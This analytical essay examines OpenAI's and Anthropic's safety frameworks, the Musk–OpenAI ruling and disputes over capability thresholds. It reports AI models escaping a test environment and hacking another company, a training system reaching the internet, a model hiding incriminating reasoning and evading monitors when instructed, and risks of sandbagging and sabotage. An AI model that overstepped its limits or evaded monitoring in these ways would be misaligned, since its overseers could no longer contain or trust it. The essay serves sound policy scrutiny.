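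Shortly before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims, leaving only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment from his original 26 claims. Fortune (2026) reported that he sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, the restoration of OpenAI's nonprofit status, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* records the reply from OpenAI's lawyers that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded charities in the world. This is a good answer if the charity's purpose was to raise money for humanity's benefit, but it does not address Musk's argument that the charity existed to develop the technology itself,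 in the open.

The jury never reached this disagreement. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, nine jurors found that Musk had brought both claims too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language analysis of the litigation, explains that the verdict form required them to skip the remaining questions if they reached that conclusion. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its findings two days later, without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, what the Charter means or whether AGI exists.

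The time limits are a particular problem for promises about a distant technology. The cut-off for the charitable trust claim was August 2021, three years before Musk sued, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. If he knew or should have known of the harm before then, he was too late. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have seen the full extent until 2023. Courts have good reasons for time limits, since memories fade and companies make plans. But when an organisation moves away from its purpose slowly, a donor may not have enough evidence of a breach until it is too late to sue.

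Musk said he would appeal. On 19 May his lawyers asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ended. Mondaq's analysis, which covers events to 10 August, found neither such a judgment nor a formal notice of appeal. Musk's company xAI did appeal to the Ninth Circuit that summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

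In July the judge appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal. It also gave a trial date of 15 March 2027 for a separate antitrust suit by Musk's companies against OpenAI in Texas. That suit is about ChatGPT's place on the iPhone and does not involve the founding documents.

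## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and two disputes over its thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of the company's safety framework, which it first published in December 2023. The Charter is about a page long, while the framework is 21 pages and has tables listing particular capabilities and the safeguards each requires, which gave critics much more to check. In February 2026 they disagreed with OpenAI about whether a condition in one column of a table also limited the column beside it. In July they asked whether OpenAI's models had crossed the framework's highest threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

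### Tracked and Research Categories

The framework deals only with severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI gives some of the capabilities that could lead to such harm thresholds and required safeguards, and calls them Tracked Categories. They are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies for tracking if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

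1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a path by which the capability would cause severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the scale described above.
4. Net new: people could not bring about the same result, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

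The framework requires a plausible path to harm and a working test before OpenAI tracks a capability. OpenAI cannot trace a path to harm from an ability it has not imagined, and it may have no test for one that appeared last month. A capability that nobody foresaw could therefore go untracked even if its harms were severe, new and irreversible.

OpenAI partly deals with this through its Research Categories, which it studies but has not yet given thresholds. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without a person directing them. Another is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on safety tests than it would in real use. The rest are self-replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. In version 2, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through other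 policies.

OpenAI promised to review the Tracked Categories periodically and whenever it learned something significant, so it deals with an unforeseen capability by amending the list. That makes it hard to argue that the list already covers a capability it doesn't name. Both disputes in 2026 were about cybersecurity, which was on the list from the start.

### High, Critical and who decides

Each Tracked Category has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly strengthen an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could open a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing such a model, even if it does not plan to release it.

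In self-improvement, for example, a model is rated High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is rated Critical if it can do AI research without people, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it set in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which can ask for deeper studies before weighing all the evidence and making a recommendation. The chief executive or a deputy appoints the panel's members, makes the final decision and can act without the panel, although the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same people. This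 process settles questions quickly, but nobody outside OpenAI has a say in what the framework's terms mean.

The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the other developer.

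### The row about hacking

The February dispute was about the entry for High capability in cybersecurity. Its logic is easiest to see laid out as OpenAI arranged it:

| What makes a model High | The risk | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| It removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws | Malicious users could carry out many more attacks and upset the balance between attack and defence | Strong security controls; safeguards against misuse, for external deployment |
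| (the same) | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could get around OpenAI's technical restrictions could damage its ability to track and reduce every other risk | Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment |

OpenAI's table puts both risks in one cell of a single row and all the safeguards in the next, so pairing them as above slightly favours OpenAI's interpretation. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Large-scale internal deployment presumably means heavy use within OpenAI.

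GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months. But the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, acknowledges that this monitoring looked at activity only after it happened. It could not prevent harm well enough for a Safeguards Report, the document in which OpenAI has to show that its protections are adequate.

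So OpenAI had complied only if the framework did not require those safeguards for this model. OpenAI said the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy. In the same safety report, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and it promised to make the autonomy condition more explicit in future versions.

### Reading the row both ways

OpenAI's interpretation has a sensible basis. The column of requirements is headed "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard is meant for a particular risk. Only one risk in the row, that of getting around OpenAI's restrictions, calls for protection against a misaligned model, and the autonomy condition applies to that risk. If a model cannot create the risk, the safeguard is unnecessary. The interpretation also fits the safeguard's apparent purpose, because a model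 that needs a person to direct it has fewer opportunities for sabotage.

But OpenAI wrote other conditions into the column of requirements, limiting the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. If it had also wanted to limit them to autonomous models, that column was the natural place to say so. The exception for careless competitors shows that OpenAI could write detailed conditions when it wanted them.

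Critics can also cite the table of Research Categories. In the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI listed a response that requires a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Read literally, this entry makes High capability enough to trigger the report. OpenAI could answer that the entry covers only models with long-range autonomy, since that is the subject of the row, and that the column is headed "potential response". But the autonomy row has no wording like "the discovered capability", which OpenAI used in the row on undermining safeguards and which clearly assumes that somebody has found the capability in the model.

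Comparing these tables is of limited use. The Research Categories entry calls for a report when a model is High in any category, while the main table requires misalignment safeguards at High only for hacking, so the drafters evidently did not check every line against every other.

An appendix is harder for OpenAI to explain. It lists claims that the company might make to show that it has dealt with the danger of a misaligned model. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and the suggested evidence is a test of long-range autonomy. This implies that OpenAI would make the claim in a Safeguards Report. On OpenAI's interpretation, however, a High model needs the report only if it has long-range autonomy, and in that case OpenAI could not claim that the model lacks it. The claim would therefore have no use at the High level, which the appendix covers. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, and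 drafters do include redundant words, as the argument over Statement D in the ABM Treaty shows. Still, the appendix makes much better sense if every High model needs a report.

Outsiders had also noticed the requirement long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published when version 2 appeared, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is one reader's summary, but it was written before anyone had a model to defend or attack. OpenAI, by contrast, explained its intended meaning in the document that announced the model, and cited nothing from 2025 to show that it had always meant this.

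The better reading is that High capability alone triggered the requirement. OpenAI's reading is possible, but it requires moving a condition from one column of the table to another. Any doubt should count against OpenAI, which drafted the table and could have corrected it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that he saw no ambiguity.

### Whether the model lacked autonomy

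OpenAI's defence also depended on its claim to Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests. The company said its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. In the safety report, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and no threshold for it. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks.

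The results in the OpenAI report were mixed. The model completed 80 per cent of the company's simulated network attacks, up from 53 per cent for the previous coding model, and OpenAI thought this suggested better long-horizon autonomy. American government testers saw it make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular ran a benchmark of multi-stage operations, the model solved none of the challenges. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks alone.

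OpenAI treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule out that level. On autonomy, it said it did not yet have evidence that the model had the ability, and proceeded as though the model lacked it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have applied the misalignment safeguards even under its own interpretation of the table.

The definitions also overlap. A model can count as High by automating entire hacking operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out enough steps to realise a High threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model that can automate entire hacking operations therefore comes close to having long-range autonomy, except that the definition of autonomy also includes tricking people when an attack requires it. OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex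 could automate whole operations, so it is hard to see how the company could be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

OpenAI lacked the kind of evidence its own appendix calls for. But none of this shows that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous inside the company, and the monitoring suggested that it rarely misbehaved.

### A state law that enforces the company's own promises

A dispute like this can now have legal consequences, because California's SB 53 makes frameworks enforceable and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

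OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December 2026. A court might well have hesitated to fine OpenAI over a table that a reasonable person could read in two ways. But OpenAI could have avoided the problem by changing the text before releasing the model, an option that both Calvin and the Midas Project pointed out. Under OpenAI's own rules, the change needed only a recommendation from its advisory group and the chief executive's approval.

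### Whether the July models were Critical

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Several experts thought this showed that the models had reached the Critical threshold for hacking (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI had treated GPT-5.6 only as High.

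A model reaches Critical if it can work alone to produce "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened" critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Johnston thought that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical, but he saw room for dispute over the words "all severity levels". They might mean that a model has to produce exploits of the most serious kind, such as those that give an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system, and it was unclear whether the July models had done so. The word "all" must add something, since otherwise a model that finds only minor flaws could qualify. But the threshold is about what a model can do,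 and no single incident could show every level of severity. If OpenAI waited until it had seen every level, the threshold would give no warning.

The word "many" raises a similar problem. One company's systems are not many, but a model that gets into an unfamiliar and well-defended system can probably get into others. The July incident was therefore good but not conclusive evidence that the models met the flaw-finding test. OpenAI needed to test them on other systems before it could reasonably conclude that they did not meet it.

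OpenAI would have more trouble using the word "hardened" in its defence. To argue that the systems the models got through were not well defended, it would have to include its own test environment, which had failed to contain them. OpenAI would probably not want to call that environment an easy target, though California's attorney general later did in a lawsuit.

The attack-strategy test fits the July incident better because it doesn't include "all" or "many". OpenAI could object that nobody gave the models the goal of attacking Hugging Face, since the models were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. The drafters apparently pictured a person choosing the target and a model working out the method. Here the models chose the target too. That is an unexpected form of the capability, but it involves more independence than the drafters described, so it would be strange to exempt a model for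 needing less instruction.

The framework contains some evidence that its drafters would have worried about an attack of this sort. They listed hacking OpenAI's own infrastructure among the harms a Critical model might cause, and gave operations based on newly discovered flaws as an example of novel operations. In May 2026, two months before the incident became public, OpenAI published a second framework that repeats the Critical wording and adds examples, including "self-directed campaign orchestration" and long operations without human intervention. Those examples are better evidence of what OpenAI meant than anything it said after the incident, because it wrote them before it had an incident to explain.

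Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical designation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, the company needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. Both had a good case under the attack-strategy test. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about it but promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

### Tests that could do harm

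Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had said that misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. The models in July had reportedly worked by themselves for days, so he asked where the safeguards were now.

The scope clause might have given OpenAI an answer. At the High level, the clause requires those safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and a model taking a test may not count as deployed. Strong security controls apply while OpenAI is developing a High model, but the other safeguards are not required until people start to use it. The full set must be in place during development only at the Critical level. Much therefore depended on whether the July models were High or Critical.

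The framework's testing instructions made this more important. OpenAI calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so that the results show everything an attacker might get out of it. This measures ability well, provided the test itself is harmless. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the July models were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had intended to keep them in an isolated test area. OpenAI later said its normal production safeguards would have prevented the incident.

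This looks like a real gap at the High level. The drafters had considered misaligned models in general, but they wrote the High safeguards mainly for models in use and apparently did not expect a routine evaluation to affect another company. No fair reading of "large-scale internal deployment" covers every test, so OpenAI needed to add a rule about testing.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

While critics were still asking about the July models, OpenAI was testing a stronger one, which it called Astra. Its public decisions followed quickly:

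| Date in 2026 | Classification | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | GPT-5.6 Sol is High; Astra may be Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Unchanged | Reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Unchanged | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
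| 3 September | Astra is Critical | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. It confirmed that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but did not explain how it had applied the threshold's wording to the model's behaviour in July. It also gave no classification for the unreleased model involved. By September it was calling Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it had evidently not put the unreleased model at that level.

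OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the reasons for the Critical designation. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for developing exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built another set from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, including one that gave it full control of a computer.

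These results show how OpenAI applies the Critical wording. Astra had demonstrated the serious kind of exploit that Johnston thought the July models might lack. But OpenAI did not wait for examples of every severity level, and the expert tests it described covered one browser and one operating system. If that was enough to show ability against "many" systems, OpenAI could not fairly exclude the July models just because they had attacked only a few. It could still exclude them if their exploits were less severe, but outsiders would need an explanation to judge that.

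The "cannot rule out" stage was a sensible response to inconclusive evidence, and OpenAI had used the same approach with GPT-5.3-Codex. Because of it, the company began tightening security more than three weeks before it was sure.

### Whether OpenAI halted development

For a Critical model, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards suitable for that level. Whether its pauses kept this promise depends on when the duty to halt began, how much work it covered and what would end it.

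On a strict reading, the duty began on 7 August. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards during development both for models that had reached Critical and for those OpenAI forecast would reach it. OpenAI also routinely treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. If the duty began only with the formal designation on 1 September, it had no effect on Astra, because OpenAI had restarted its large training run four days before that. On that reading, a company could avoid a halt by taking longer to announce its conclusion.

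The pauses did not cover all of Astra's development. On 7 August OpenAI stopped the activities that fell short of its new security requirements, while others continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI later said it had paused "certain" frontier training, including some of Astra's. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back certain larger runs for future versions of the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's concern to both the July incident and Astra's results. "Halt further development" most naturally means stopping all work that makes the model more capable, which OpenAI did not do.

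OpenAI's best defence is that it promised to halt only until it had "specified" suitable standards, which it could do before every safeguard was finished. On 7 August it listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limited network access and monitoring of all Astra's activity as an agent. If those were the required standards, work that met them could continue and only the rest had to stop, which is roughly what OpenAI did. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said the paused work would remain paused for as long as it took to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

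Nobody outside OpenAI can check this defence. The framework lists detailed security practices for High models but contains nothing equivalent for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, and a reader could reasonably have expected that update to include the missing standards. Instead, OpenAI announced safeguards in blog posts, reached the Critical level and released the model without first updating the framework. This did not clearly break a commitment, because OpenAI had said only that it expected to make the update. But it left OpenAI to decide both what the standards for Critical models were and whether it had met them.

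On balance, the pauses served the purpose of the promise better than they followed its wording. They made some dangerous work wait for better protection, which set OpenAI back in its race with competitors. OpenAI can fairly say that it slowed down, but to say that it kept the promise, it would have to publish the standard it had specified by 7 August and show that the work it allowed to continue met that standard.

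### Whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient

The framework also required safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk before Astra's release. OpenAI judged that it had met this requirement, and its test results give some support for that judgment. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also designed a test based on the July incident, which gave the models tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra attempted none.

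But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. Some of OpenAI's monitoring relies on that reasoning. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that Astra did this mainly when testers asked it to, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall.

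So one layer of protection had become stronger while another had become easier to evade. The framework gives no figure for deciding whether the combination was "sufficient". It leaves that judgement to the chief executive, whose decision the board can reverse. The public announcement that Astra was Critical came two days before the launch, which gave outside experts almost no time to question the decision.

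### A second framework for regulators

By the time of the July incident, OpenAI had two frameworks. On 28 May 2026 it had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its official framework under SB 53 and a summary of its safety arrangements for the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond what the law requires.

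The new document covers more kinds of danger, including harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out, and loss of control over a model. It also takes its definition of serious harm from SB 53, whose threshold is much lower than thousands of deaths. OpenAI promises to publish the reasons for any material change within 30 days.

In the document OpenAI has put forward for enforcement under SB 53, the highest tier for hacking repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word but omits the promise to halt development, which is the company's most demanding. OpenAI makes a milder promise instead, not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. The document applies to models that OpenAI has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally.

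This may explain why Fortune described the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in February and as voluntary in July. It is less clear which document counted as OpenAI's official framework between January, when SB 53 took effect, and May. The Midas Project's legal argument about GPT-5.3-Codex works only if that document was the Preparedness Framework. Developers should state which document is their official framework. A legislature could also prevent the problem by treating every safety promise a developer publishes as part of its framework, though companies might then promise less.

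### California's lawsuit and the promised rewrite

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, responded to the July incident by opening an investigation and serving OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI said that it looked forward to providing information, and that it had strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings.

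On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. His office accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The newspaper described claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. A court could decide such claims without ruling on what "all severity levels" means or whether OpenAI halted development. The framework could still be evidence of what the company knew and what it had told the public.

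Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI's own documents would make it hard for the company to argue otherwise. In April 2025 it had described a model that could combine hacking ability with long-range autonomy and get around the restrictions on it, and in May 2026 it had described self-directed hacking campaigns. OpenAI had foreseen the type of capability involved, though not this particular incident, and the gap was in its rules for testing.

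OpenAI has since written more about training and testing in documents outside the Preparedness Framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was working on a framework to make this a rule. That month it had paused its most advanced training again after a system in training reached the internet, and it later resumed training without internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, described separate protections for research, internal use and release, which would cover much of what the old High safeguards missed.

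OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023. No new version appears to have been published by early December 2026. The table row that OpenAI called ambiguous in February, and promised to clarify, still has the same wording.

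## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general release. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks, so Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no threshold for hacking, whereas OpenAI had one and argued with critics about its wording.

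### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic (2023) introduced the first version of the policy as a public commitment, but said it would "evolve over time". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. If it could not put the required safeguards in place at once, the policy allowed interim measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

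Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this commitment with separate lists of Anthropic's plans and its recommendations for the industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
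| Significantly helping expert-backed teams to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same kind of argument about well-resourced attackers |
| Opportunities for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
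| Automating research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security | Record and analyse all critical AI development, and try to develop much stronger security | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. An outside expert must review a report only if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important.

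Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving models at the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it must wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic must wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic has no duty to delay when several developers are close together and some are careless, which may be the most likely situation.

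### Reasons for the change and replies to them

Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also acted slowly, and Anthropic doubted that one company could provide the safeguards that later models might need. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

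These reasons supported Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally. The company could have avoided the difficulty by defining the unfinished higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected that option because it would undermine the "intended spirit" of the policy. Openly withdrawing a promise was better than keeping the wording while making it meaningless.

Some critics had understood the old policy as binding on Anthropic. They pointed out that its if-then commitments promised a delay, with no stated exception if competitors carried on. Anthropic's defenders replied that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar commitments.

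The defenders are right that Anthropic did not break the policy by amending it. But a promise to pause matters most when a lab has strong reasons not to pause, and competition is the main one. If competition also justifies withdrawing the promise, outsiders could never have relied on it much.

Ambiguous test results are a weaker reason for Anthropic to relax its own commitments, because under the old policy it was already supposed to assume in such cases that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic complained that uncertain results did not persuade governments and competitors to act. This explains why the policy had less influence than Anthropic hoped, but it does not by itself justify relaxing the commitments.

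### How hacking dropped out of the policy

Version 2.2 had no hacking threshold either, but it named "Cyber Operations" as a capability that needed significant investigation. This meant models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive attacks, for example by discovering new flaws. Anthropic set no threshold because the same abilities might help defenders. It promised to test its models, consult experts and consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments". The drafters had therefore foreseen, in May 2025, both the capability and roughly the response that Anthropic chose eleven months later.

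Version 3.0 dropped the entry on hacking, and Anthropic did not explain why when it announced the new policy. On the day the policy took effect, Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. It had seen signs during training that the model would be very capable. Hacking was a foreseen danger, though none of this proves that the drafters knew how well the model could hack. The removal of the entry is better evidence that the new policy did not cover hacking than the absence of an entry alone would be.

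The best argument that version 3.0 did cover hacking comes from its automated-research threshold. The threshold's general wording applies to systems that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers" in fields, such as weapons development, where fast progress could threaten international security. Searching for software flaws is a kind of research, and a tool that exploits them can be a weapon.

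However, the policy's test for whether a model has crossed the threshold concerns only AI research. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations would focus on AI research "for now". A court might have given more weight to the threshold's broader wording, but Anthropic leaves such questions to its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer also helps propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees.

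The sabotage threshold covers some hacking. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examined whether Mythos Preview might misuse its access to the company's systems, for example by planting hidden flaws in code or tampering with safety research. It noted that the model's cybersecurity skills made it better at getting around restrictions, and rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. The assessment excludes deliberate misuse by people, such as a criminal using the model to attack a hospital.

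### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a separate chapter on hacking. The model solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from a public set of hacking competitions, succeeding in all ten attempts at each. In another test, Anthropic asked models to write exploits for known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. Anthropic's previous best model succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably.

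Outside testers found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It could not complete a simulation involving industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured test environment. The simulated networks also lacked many of the defences of real ones, so the results, though alarming, did not show that the model could break into every system.

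Anthropic wrote that it withheld the model largely because of these abilities, and added in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It concluded that catastrophic risks from the dangers the policy did list remained low. The policy therefore would have allowed a general release with the existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

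Partners received access through Project Glasswing, a programme that limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their use for three categories of activity. The most dangerous included building computer worms, which almost never has a legitimate purpose. The middle category included writing exploits, and the least dangerous included looking for security flaws, which defenders do constantly. Anthropic did not automatically block any of the three, because that would have hindered defenders. For future models on general release, it planned to block the most dangerous category and many requests in the middle one.

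Anthropic rated the remaining danger from sabotage and from chemical and biological weapons, which the policy covers, but the system card has no such rating for the danger from people using the model to hack. It reports only what the model can do and how Anthropic will limit access.

### Whether the policy's purpose guided the decision

There is a reasonable case that the policy covered Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Anthropic said the policy was an attempt to address risks "not present at the time the policy is written", and a model that suddenly becomes very good at hacking fits that description well. The list of dangers in a Risk Report is only a minimum. The policy also helped Anthropic deal with hacking. Its older rules on biological weapons had pushed the company to develop software that detects dangerous requests, and it used similar technology to monitor Mythos Preview.

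But the policy's aim that benefits should exceed costs could also have supported a general release. Anthropic could have argued that thousands of small companies would be left exposed without the model to find their own security flaws. No threshold in the policy would have forbidden this. The argument would have been easier to make if a competitor had already released an equally capable model, because the policy emphasizes what other developers do.

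Discretion outside the policy therefore better explains Anthropic's cautious decision. Anthropic's footnote is strong evidence for this, because the company had good reason to credit its own policy for the decision and declined to. The decision fits the policy's purpose, but the policy did not require it, so the next company to face a similar choice may not be as cautious.

Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations of the policy, and an outside firm reviews about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Neither safeguard would have helped if Anthropic had released the model widely, because a wide release would not have violated a threshold. Anthropic also chose who could use the model. It later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, but the policy contains no criteria for selecting them.

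Anthropic could have closed the gap by adding a hacking threshold to the policy, but there is none in the public change log's entries for the next three versions (Anthropic, 2026).

### A bioweapons threshold read by its purpose

For biological weapons, by contrast, Anthropic read its policy more narrowly than it was worded. The threshold for new weapons applied to a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams. In the system card, Anthropic accepted that on a "very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making the teams generally more productive. It rejected this reading because it had meant the threshold to cover a much larger change, comparable to having constant access to a world-leading expert.

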